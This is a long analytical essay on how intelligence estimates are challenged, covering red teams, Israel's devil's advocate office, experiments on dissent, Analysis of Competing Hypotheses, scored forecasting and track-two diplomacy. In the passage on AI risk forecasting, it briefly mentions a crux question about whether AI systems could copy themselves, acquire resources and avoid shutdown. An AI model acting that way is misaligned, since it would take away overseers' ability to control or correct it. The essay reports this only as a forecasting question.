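The next well-known challenge came in the spring of 2011, after CIA analysts had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there but had no photograph or witness to confirm it. The lead analyst put the chance at about 95 per cent, others put it nearer 80, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. Morell told President Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. He said the estimates differed because officers who had worked on successful operations against al-Qaeda were confident, while those who had lived through the Iraq failure were wary.

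Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, learned of the operation late and was troubled that no outsider had reviewed the evidence. With support from John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, he gave a small group of analysts who had not worked on the case about two days to look for other explanations. They considered whether the house belonged to a different member of al-Qaeda or to a criminal with no link to it, and whether bin Laden had lived there and left. None of these explained the evidence better than his presence did. But the red team was less confident than the CIA, and its most sceptical member put the chance that he was there at about 40 per cent.

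Leiter reported this at the final White House meeting on 28 April and pointed out that even 40 per cent was far better than anything the government had had in ten years. According to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*, Obama had already decided that the range of figures gave him little information. He called the matter a "flip of the coin" and told his advisers that he could not assume any greater certainty in making his decision. He ordered the raid, and on 2 May American commandos found bin Laden in the house and killed him.

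Obama later complained that such probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. He was right that the figures all came from the same file, so the four opinions were not independent evidence. But he lost information by rounding them to 50 per cent, since 95, 80, 60 and 40 average about 69. On the Brier score, where lower is better, 69 would have scored 0.10 and 50 scored 0.25, while the chief analyst's 95 scored less than 0.01. One outcome cannot establish whose judgement was better, and an estimate of 40 per cent would have been sensible if the evidence was as thin as Morell thought.

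The red team did not change the decision and probably changed no one's mind. It was still of some value, because the President knew before he acted that people with no stake in the theory had tried and failed to replace it. If the commandos had found a stranger in the house, he would also have known that he had been plainly warned of the risk. If the analysts had found something important, two days would have left little time to act on it.

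### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel has kept a permanent office to challenge threat estimates. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, largely because its military intelligence directorate believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers and missiles able to strike deep into Israel. Officers interpreted the warnings to fit this theory, which Israelis still call "the Concept". A commission led by the judge Shimon Agranat blamed the theory and the officers who had clung to it. It recommended that other bodies also produce assessments, so that the government would not depend on one.

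The directorate itself then created a small internal unit to argue against prevailing judgements. Its nickname comes from an Aramaic phrase in the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, said in 2007 that experienced officers staff the unit, may choose their own subjects, and send their papers to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. In principle, this avoids two weaknesses of the American cases. The unit can challenge a judgement without waiting for a request, which in 2002 was left to the agencies, and it need not start only two days before a decision.

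The unit did not prevent a second major surprise attack on 7 October 2023, when Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred, wanted calm and preferred economic benefits to full-scale war. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for an assault much like the one that took place, but officers had treated it as an aspiration beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

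Israeli journalists have reported that the devil's advocate office also questioned the assumption about Hamas in the weeks before the attack, and that senior officers did not change their assessment. Outsiders cannot tell how specific the warnings were without seeing the papers. A general remark that Hamas might be more ready to fight than people thought would have been much less useful than a warning about the plan. If the reports are correct, the office did what its founders intended, but its readers treated its dissent as routine.

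Commanders will discount disagreement from an office that they know exists to disagree, for the same reason that a reader should discount an alarm from a panel of hawks. The signals analyst had no duty to disagree. She had reached her conclusion from the evidence, against the view of her superiors, so her warning deserved more weight than a devil's advocate's, but she had no more success.

### American estimates since 2025

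Outside challenges to official estimates are easiest to judge when the estimators are free to respond. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged in a memorandum that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the US activities of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal gang, though FBI analysts partly dissented. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked a 1798 law to deport alleged members. According to emails later published by the press, Joe Kent, an aide to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the President.

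In May Gabbard dismissed the two senior CIA officers who led the Council. An intelligence official gave two reasons, a "toxic work environment" and a history of politicising intelligence, but offered no evidence, according to the Reuters report in Japan Today, *Top U.S. spy agencies feud over turf, mission*. The Director is legally responsible for the Council and may choose who runs it. But when members of Congress made the same charge of politicisation about NIE 95-19 in 1996, seven outsiders examined the files and rejected it before anyone lost a job.

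In August 2025 the Pentagon also removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, his analysts had concluded in a preliminary assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, whereas Trump had insisted that the strikes destroyed it. Also in August, Gabbard withdrew the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence, again without offering proof. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that disagree with the White House's views.

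The Council also lost its most important contributor. The CIA stopped co-authoring its assessments in 2025 amid a feud with Gabbard's office, Reuters reported in November 2026 in a story that The Straits Times carried as *Little lily pads*. Five current and former officials said that none of the Council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The agencies dispute parts of this. A CIA spokeswoman said that the agency "participates fully" in the Council's process, and an official in the Director's office said that output was close to its historical trend. Most of the critics were anonymous, and some had lost their posts under this administration, so they had reason to judge it harshly. But *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, a version of the story on the news site Drudge Retort, cites an intelligence official who said that the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments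 again in recent months, which implies that it had stopped.

Two separate analytical operations might provide the rival interpretations that Sherman Kent valued, but only if someone compares their conclusions. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, complained that officials could instead choose whichever "lily pad" they wanted to listen to. A president who hears from one agency that a threat is near, and does not learn that another disagrees, is in the same position as the White House aides whom Feith's staff briefed in 2002.

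Gabbard also took a narrow view of the estimators' job. When senators asked her in March 2026 whether Iran had posed an imminent threat, she answered that this was for the President to determine. *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering*, written by a former intelligence officer for The Contrarian, objected that analysts' work is to assess capability, intention and timing. "Imminent" is partly a legal term, and a president must decide how much danger justifies a war. But the agencies had estimated when Iran could build a missile able to reach America, and their estimate did not support "soon".

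Gabbard left office in June 2026. Her successor, Jay Clayton, took over in August, and one official told Reuters that Clayton recognises the Council's value. The Council was in poor condition when he arrived. Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) reported that its chairman, whose views were close to Gabbard's, had stepped down, leaving it without a leader for the second time in less than a year.

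### Which challenges were useful?

The table sets the challenges side by side, with the missile case divided between its two panels.

| | Gates panel, 1996 | Rumsfeld commission, 1998 | Pentagon policy staff, 2002 | Abbottabad red team, 2011 | Israeli office, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the missile estimate sound? | How large is the missile threat? | How close are Iraq and al-Qaeda? | Is bin Laden in the house? | Any it chooses |
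| Who chose the challengers | Director of Central Intelligence | Leaders of both parties in Congress | The policy office | Head of another agency | Military intelligence |
| Mandate | Review assumptions and conclusions | Assess the threat, not the response | Reread the intelligence for links | Find other explanations | Argue against prevailing views |
| Evidence | Estimate and its files | Broad secret access | Agencies' reports | Full file, two days | Internal intelligence |
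| Conclusion | Right, but badly argued | Threat nearer than thought | Close ties | Perhaps, at 40 per cent or more | Reportedly doubted that Hamas was deterred |
| Use | Little effect on the debate | Shaped the 1999 estimate | Briefed to the White House | Heard, but changed nothing | Reportedly set aside |
| What proved true | No new threat by 2010 | First North Korean test in 2017 | No operational link | He was there | Hamas attacked |

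The commission and the Pentagon staff had the most effect on policy, although both overstated the threat. The Gates panel was right but could not stop Congress from moving the other way. Supporters of missile defence, or of war with Iraq, could use an alarming finding to argue for action, whereas a finding that the danger was distant was a reason to wait.

Formal independence mattered less than one might expect. Deutch was responsible for the estimate, and he chose Gates, a former head of the same agencies, to lead the panel that reviewed it. A suspicious reader in 1996 could fairly have discounted the panel's support for the estimators. Its report was still useful, because the members gave reasons that others could check, such as the length of China's missile programme, and because they criticised the estimate severely even though they agreed with it. The Pentagon staff were independent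 of the CIA, but they answered to people who already wanted a particular result.

The more useful challengers also had a definite question, such as whether bin Laden was in the house or whether a missile threat would appear by 2010. A forecast of "within five years of a decision" could not be proved wrong in the same way, and neither could a claim that two secretive parties had a relationship. The analysts whose work the Gates panel and the red team questioned also knew what the criticism was, unlike those challenged by the Pentagon staff, so they could correct a mistaken objection before it reached a president.

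Five challenges in four cases are too few to establish a rule or to separate the effects of a clear question, a mixed panel and an open exchange, especially since the same panel often had more than one of these. The selection of cases is also skewed. Historians know about 2002 and 2023 because disaster followed, while a devil's advocate who quietly talked an agency out of a bad estimate would probably have left no public record. Chance also affects how the reviewers are judged. If North Korea had moved faster, or bin Laden had left Abbottabad a month before the raid, the same reviewers using the same methods would look much better or much worse.

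## Do devil's advocates, structured methods and scored forecasts improve judgement?

Each panel and red team described so far worked on its question once, so nobody can say how the same estimate would have turned out without it. Experimenters can give many people the same problem, randomly choose who uses a method, and compare the results. Psychologists have run such experiments on appointed dissenters, on a technique that intelligence agencies teach their analysts, and on forecasts about world politics.

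### Assigned and sincere dissent

Much of the early research on devil's advocates concerned business decisions. Typically, some participants received a plan from an expert adviser, and others received the plan with a critique of it. A related technique, dialectical inquiry, adds a complete counter-plan. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk statistically combined the studies of devil's advocacy in a meta-analysis. He found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of research on team conflict. In a paper on groups that met in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk also concluded that both techniques had improved group performance compared with expert advice alone.

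Those studies compared an appointed critic with no critic. An agency can also have its estimates challenged by somebody who really disagrees, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether both kinds of critic have the same effect. She describes her first experiment, begun in 1998, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering. Every participant favoured a low sum, under $150,000. The messages that each one read from the other three were scripted. In some groups all three agreed with the participant, and in others one of them argued for a high sum. This dissenter made identical arguments to participants who believed the dissent was sincere and to those who knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

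Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to improve the devil's advocate by varying what the group knew about her beliefs. In one version the group didn't know her view, in another they knew she privately agreed with the majority, and in a third they knew she believed what she was arguing. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent increased the number of solutions, and it also produced more creative ones. The third version is the most informative comparison because that advocate held the same belief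 as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, so the only difference was that she had been asked to argue it. Nemeth suspects that people argue differently with someone who is playing a part, since they cannot change that person's mind.

Nemeth says she had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them, so a result from another laboratory is useful. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured each group's bias towards seeking information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, partly by affecting the group's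 confidence.

None of this establishes that dissent makes people more accurate, because there is no correct payment for pain and suffering, and a long list of solutions may not contain a good one. Better evidence comes from Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), whose experiment in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* had a correct answer. They gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates and divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate.

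That last result supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can help a group even when wrong, but the result depends on group members knowing different things. Team B and the government's analysts had the same file, so their disagreement could bring out different interpretations of it but not facts missing from it.

Appointed critics may still help a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked groups of three to divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. People in this position tend to keep putting money into a losing choice, but this tendency was weaker in groups that had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. That does not necessarily mean those groups behaved more rationally, because staying with a choice that has lost money is sometimes right.

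Outside the laboratory, the benefits of disagreement are hard to find. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 95 samples that found almost no correlation (−0.01) between disagreement about the work and team performance. This doesn't show that disagreement has no effect, since teams may argue more when they are already in trouble. Another explanation, from De Dreu and Weingart, is that mild conflict helps but the benefit disappears as conflict grows more intense. The 1976 meeting on Soviet objectives, with its "badly mauled" junior analysts, may be an example.

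Sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent, but nobody can order it, so anyone organising a challenge has to recruit people who already disagree. A panel of such people will usually report what it was expected to report, so its verdict tells a reader little. The experiments suggest using dissenters to make the original analysts search more widely. The analysts' second judgement is then more informative than the dissenters' verdict. In 1976, the most useful product of this type was the CIA staff's review of their own old estimates.

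Researchers have recently tried using AI systems as devil's advocates. In a randomised experiment that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, groups made decisions with advice from one AI system while a language model argued against either that advice or the majority's opinion. The researchers found evidence that a model arguing against the advice helped groups judge when to rely on it. Superiors cannot threaten a model's career, which removes one obstacle that human critics face. But everyone knows the model has been told to object, and Nemeth's third version suggests that this knowledge alone can cancel the benefit. The experiment did not compare the model with a sincere human dissenter.

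### A structured technique: Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Agencies also teach methods that an analyst can use alone. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. He worried that analysts settle early on one explanation and then notice whatever supports it.

An analyst using ACH draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She discards evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, because it cannot help her choose between them. She then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it first. Finally, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

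ACH ignores positive ratings because the same evidence can fit rival hypotheses. An accurate Soviet missile was consistent with both a plan to strike first and a wish to deter, so an analyst who only collected consistent facts could have confirmed either. But the rule also discards good evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of a hypothesis that fits four pieces of evidence very well and one very badly, and so scores −2. A rival that fits one piece slightly, conflicts slightly with another and is unaffected by the other three scores −1, so it ranks as more likely. Under the rules of probability, the four good fits would count too, each multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio. ACH also ignores how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

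The American government's *Tradecraft Primer* nevertheless claimed, without citing evidence, that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data. Earlier tests were small. One, with 24 people, found that ACH reduced bias in participants with no analytic experience but not in those who had some. The 2018 paper reports a larger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had on average 14 months' experience. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines how the analysts in the same trial worked, so the two papers count as one experiment.

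The researchers assigned half the analysts at random to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The others took the course only after the experiment. Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and which of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, the man had. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. The calculation multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each observed characteristic in that tribe, then divides the four results by their total so that they add up to 100 per cent.

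The last column of the table repeats the calculation without the population shares, which ACH does not tell analysts to use.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if one ignores the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

An analyst who weighed the 12 characteristics perfectly but forgot the shares would choose Acanda, the least likely answer. Three of the 25 analysts using ACH took the shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 using their own methods.

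Nine of 25 analysts in the ACH group named the correct tribe, as did eight of the 24 in the other group who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, and these were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. That difference could easily have arisen by chance, so the trial is not strong evidence that ACH does harm. But it does count against the view that analysts have nothing to lose by using ACH, which Mandel and colleagues say they often encountered among officials.

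Analysts trained in ACH were much better than untrained analysts at rating which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart. Among the untrained analysts, those who rated the characteristics well were also more accurate, but among the trained analysts they were hardly any more accurate. Dhami and colleagues found that many of the trained analysts had not followed the method. Only five of 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. Adding up both sides is the sounder practice, so these 19 may have used a better method than the one they were taught.

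A better objection to the trial is that the problem listed all four hypotheses, and the researchers told the untrained group to consider each one and explain why they rejected the others, which is much of what ACH is for. The agencies' trouble with Iraq in 2002 was that hardly anyone seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have no weapons programmes. Having to fill in a blank table with alternatives might have helped, but the trial could not detect that benefit. The researchers reply that a method which fails on an easy, tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on an unclear one. This is plausible for weighing evidence, but it does not follow for thinking of hypotheses.

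### Why averaging did better

The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. People tend to overstate each possibility when they consider it separately. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100, which cut the average error for the whole sample from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

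Averaging works because people make different mistakes. If the correct probability is 46 per cent and two analysts say 70 and 30, they miss by 24 and 16 points, but their average, 50, misses by only 4. If they had said 70 and 60, their average would have missed by 19, the same as the average of their two errors. The group average never misses by more than its members do on average, and it misses by less whenever some are too high and others too low. In the trial, most of the gain came from combining just three analysts.

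Part of this gain came from averaging itself, since averaging random numbers instead of the analysts' answers also cut the error sharply. Random numbers average out to about 25 per cent for each tribe, and answering 25 for all four would have missed by about 13.5 points, which is better than the average analyst did even after the adjustment. The average of all 50 analysts missed by only 9 points, and its ranking of the tribes improved as the researchers added more people. Averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking, so the analysts' judgements did contain information that was hard to see in any one of them.

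Estimates of the probability that bin Laden was in Abbottabad ran from 40 to 95 per cent because the people making them weighed the same file differently. Averaging removes some of that difference but cannot correct an error in the file. Every analyst in the trial received accurate facts, whereas the agencies and Team B both overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so any average of their figures would have been too high.

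### Scored forecasts

In an experiment about an invented tribe, judgements can be checked because the experimenters wrote the correct answer. Forecasts of real events can also be checked if the forecaster states a probability and a date. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64 and one of 0.3 scores 0.09. If it does happen, they score 0.04 and 0.49. Some tournaments add the squared differences for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the scores.

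Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when she announces what she believes. If she believes 0.7 and reports it, she expects to score 0.21. If she says 0.95 to sound decisive, she expects about 0.27, and if she says 0.5 to avoid blame, she expects 0.25. The first term remains even when she is honest, and it is largest for events near 50 per cent. Comparing two forecasters is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions.

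The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from political experts. In 1988, for instance, he asked them whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences report urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. The agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, responded by running a four-year forecasting competition between teams of researchers.

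The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In the first two years, 743 of its most active participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Some people were consistently better than others, so their scores were not just luck. Good forecasters tended to score well on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and they revised their forecasts often. Participants who were randomly assigned to work in teams or receive training in probability also did better.

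The training result is the most useful to an agency because the training took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over an untrained group, consistently across the four years. An 11 per cent improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. This gain is modest, but the trial of ACH, which included half a day of training, showed none. The two trials used different problems and people, so they do not establish which training is better.

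It is less certain that such methods beat professional analysts. The American agencies ran a classified prediction market, in which analysts traded on the probability of events. A 2018 comparison found its forecasts substantially more accurate than those in conventional intelligence reports. Mandel (2019) urged some scepticism about that finding, although he had himself recommended that the agencies look at such methods. Intelligence reports usually describe likelihood in words, so readers had to translate the words into numbers for the comparison. When Sherman Kent asked his own board what "a serious possibility" meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Some of the error attributed to the reports may therefore have come from the translation.

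Scoring many forecasts can also reveal overconfidence that no single forecast would expose. In 2025 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman published a study of nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 countries, who had made over 60,000 judgements about military, political and economic questions. They were overwhelmingly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true less than 60 per cent of the time. A couple of minutes' instruction on this tendency made them more accurate.

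Mandel and Alan Barnes found the opposite fault, underconfidence, in over 2,000 real forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. Events that the analysts called probable happened more often than the probabilities they gave implied. The two findings are compatible because the settings differ. Friedman's officials were answering a questionnaire, while the Canadian analysts were writing official reports for which they could be held to account, and fear of blame gives analysts a reason to keep their probabilities closer to 50%.

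The right correction therefore depends on who made the estimate. Mandel and Barnes found that pushing the Canadian figures further from 50 per cent removed much of the error, but doing the same to the officials' answers would have made them worse. Choosing the right correction requires a record of past forecasts. Neither Team B nor the officials who assured President Bush's aides of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda had such a record.

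### Opponents who design the test together

Forecast scores can settle an argument only if both sides accept the question being forecast. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what evidence would decide between them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice because he was tired of scientists replying to each other's papers without changing their minds.

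Kahneman's last well-known collaboration concerned money and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. With Mellers as the neutral party, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data and published a joint paper in 2023. Each had been partly right, since happiness continued to rise with income for most people but levelled off among the unhappiest fifth. They could agree because the data already existed and both accepted them as a fair test.

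The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried similar methods on a question without such data, the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It began with a tournament of 169 people in 2022. About half were experts in particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

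In 2023 the institute recruited 22 people from the two ends of this dispute. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Over eight weeks they looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20.

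Neither side changed its view much, but the exercise showed that much of the dispute was about how soon AI might cause severe harm. When the organisers asked about such harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Both groups were small. The worried participants were all experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so a difference in training may account for part of the gap.

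By 2025 enough of the tournament's short-range questions had answers for the institute to score the forecasts. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. On three standard tests of AI systems, the experts had given the results reached by mid-2025 probabilities of about 21 to 44 per cent, and the superforecasters about 7 to 20 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

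This weakens the case for preferring the sceptics' figures because of their record. Superforecasters earned that record on political questions with horizons of about a year, and their accuracy did not carry over to a technology that was changing quickly. But the result does not show that the worried group is right either, because the institute found no relation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of extinction risk. Accurate forecasts of test scores also do not show that a forecaster is right about whether high scores lead to catastrophe.

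### Intentions, deception and unanswerable questions

Beliefs about an adversary are harder to score than most of these problems. An experimenter can reveal the correct tribe and tournament organisers can wait for the election result, but a government may never learn what a rival's leaders intended. Forecasts can only be scored if they are about something observable. Team B, for example, could have given probabilities for the number of Backfire bombers by 1984 or the deployment of SS-16 missiles, and compared its scores with the estimators' a few years later.

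Scoring those questions would have favoured the estimators on the SS-16, because they came closer to the outcome, although Team B came closer to the Soviet plan. The Brier scores would have misled an official who wanted to know what Moscow intended, since the estimators had misjudged the plan and later events happened to bring the outcome closer to their forecast. Over many questions such accidents should even out, but only if they are independent. A rival's weapons programmes depend on the same few leaders and budgets, so ten questions about them may provide little more evidence than two or three.

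Scoring forecasts also does not settle beliefs about how a rival would respond. A forecaster can estimate how likely a rival is to stop building if one's own side stops, and how likely if one's own side continues, but only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored.

The experiments also left out deception. In the trial of ACH, the researchers told the analysts to assume that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so that they would not have to doubt his answers. Nobody in a forecasting tournament arranges events to mislead the forecasters, as an adversary might. Before its attack in October 1973, Egypt presented its preparations as a routine exercise. A table of competing hypotheses could have helped analysts see that the troop movements fit both a real exercise and a disguised attack, and so should not have reassured anyone. But it would have helped only if they had listed a disguised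 attack as a hypothesis, and the Israeli officers had largely ruled that out.

Averaging forecasts does not protect against deception, because a successful deception misleads everyone in the same direction. Publishing the questions can make deception easier. If a rival knows that analysts watch for the evacuation of a city or the dispersal of submarines, it can avoid the sign or fake it. A forecaster who had done well for years using signs the adversary did not know about could then fail the one time the adversary had prepared for her.

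## Can unofficial talks between experts correct beliefs about the other side?

An analyst who studies a rival country sees only what it shows or fails to hide. Experts from that country may know why their government started a programme, which arguments its leaders have heard and what they might accept in return for stopping. Since the 1950s, scientists, scholars and retired officials from hostile countries have met privately to exchange such knowledge. In 1981 Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and the psychiatrist William Davidson named the practice "track two".

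### How a conversation could correct a belief

A private meeting can correct a government's belief only if it includes people who have a fact or a line of reasoning that the other side's analysts lack, and who are willing to share it. The listeners must then report it to their officials, and the officials must find it convincing enough to change an estimate or a policy.

Any of the four steps can fail. A government can keep its best-informed people at home, and those it allows to travel may not know its secrets. A participant who returns with a changed mind may find that colleagues no longer trust him. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who organised meetings between Israelis and Palestinians, called this the problem of re-entry. Officials may listen and do nothing. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If each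 succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all four succeed about 41 per cent of the time.

Private contact can also create a false belief. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, because he thought Washington had privately signalled it would settle for that number. The Americans asked for eight to ten, and later seven. One source of the confusion was a conversation between Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and a Soviet scientist, who apparently took a suggestion for reaching a compromise as something closer to an offer.

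Another private contact helped to clear this up. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, visited Khrushchev in April 1963 and told Kennedy that Khrushchev felt cheated. Neither government gave way on inspections. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

### Scientists and missile defence

The Dartmouth Conferences, which Cousins had started in 1960, brought together prominent Americans and Soviets, mostly to discuss politics. The Pugwash conferences were older and more technical. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons.

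At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences could make war more likely. If each side had 1,000 warheads and one side could shoot down 100, 900 would still get through in a full attack on that side. But if that side struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's warheads, it could shoot down the remaining 100. The rival would fear such a strike and build more missiles, or plan to fire early.

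The Soviet participants were unconvinced because a weapon that only shoots down other weapons seemed plainly defensive to them. The Soviet Prime Minister, Alexei Kosygin, said much the same when Robert McNamara put the argument to him in June 1967. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of these contacts, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that they helped bring about the change. Soviet scientists heard the argument repeatedly, at Pugwash and in a smaller group organised by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, and some had access to the leadership. The order of events fits his account, but the treaty had other possible causes. The Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly, and the United States was developing missiles with several warheads that could overwhelm them. In 1969 the Senate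 also narrowly approved an American system, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

A Soviet scientist could also see the case for limiting missile defence without attending a conference. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was not part of the Pugwash circle, wrote to the leadership in favour of a joint moratorium on missile defence. Evangelista's case is strongest as a claim that the meetings gave Soviet sceptics of missile defence allies and arguments, rather than that they persuaded the government.

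The Americans' most useful contribution was reasoning that a Soviet scientist could check on paper without having to trust Ruina. An American who heard a Soviet guest describe his government's peaceful aims had no comparable way to check that claim.

### Seismometers near the test site

In the 1980s a private American group obtained a different type of evidence. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. It also said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests that the two countries had set in 1974.

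In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near both countries' nuclear test sites. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the American work, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, obtained Soviet permission. By summer American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site.

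The local rock mattered because an explosion's seismic magnitude depends on the ground as well as on the yield. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. Seismologists later published approximate formulas for explosions at each site, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
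- Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A legal test of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that figure into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and report a gross violation. American officials already corrected for part of the difference, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. In early 1986, before the private project began, the CIA had adopted a method that gave lower yield estimates, so the scientists' work did not cause that change.

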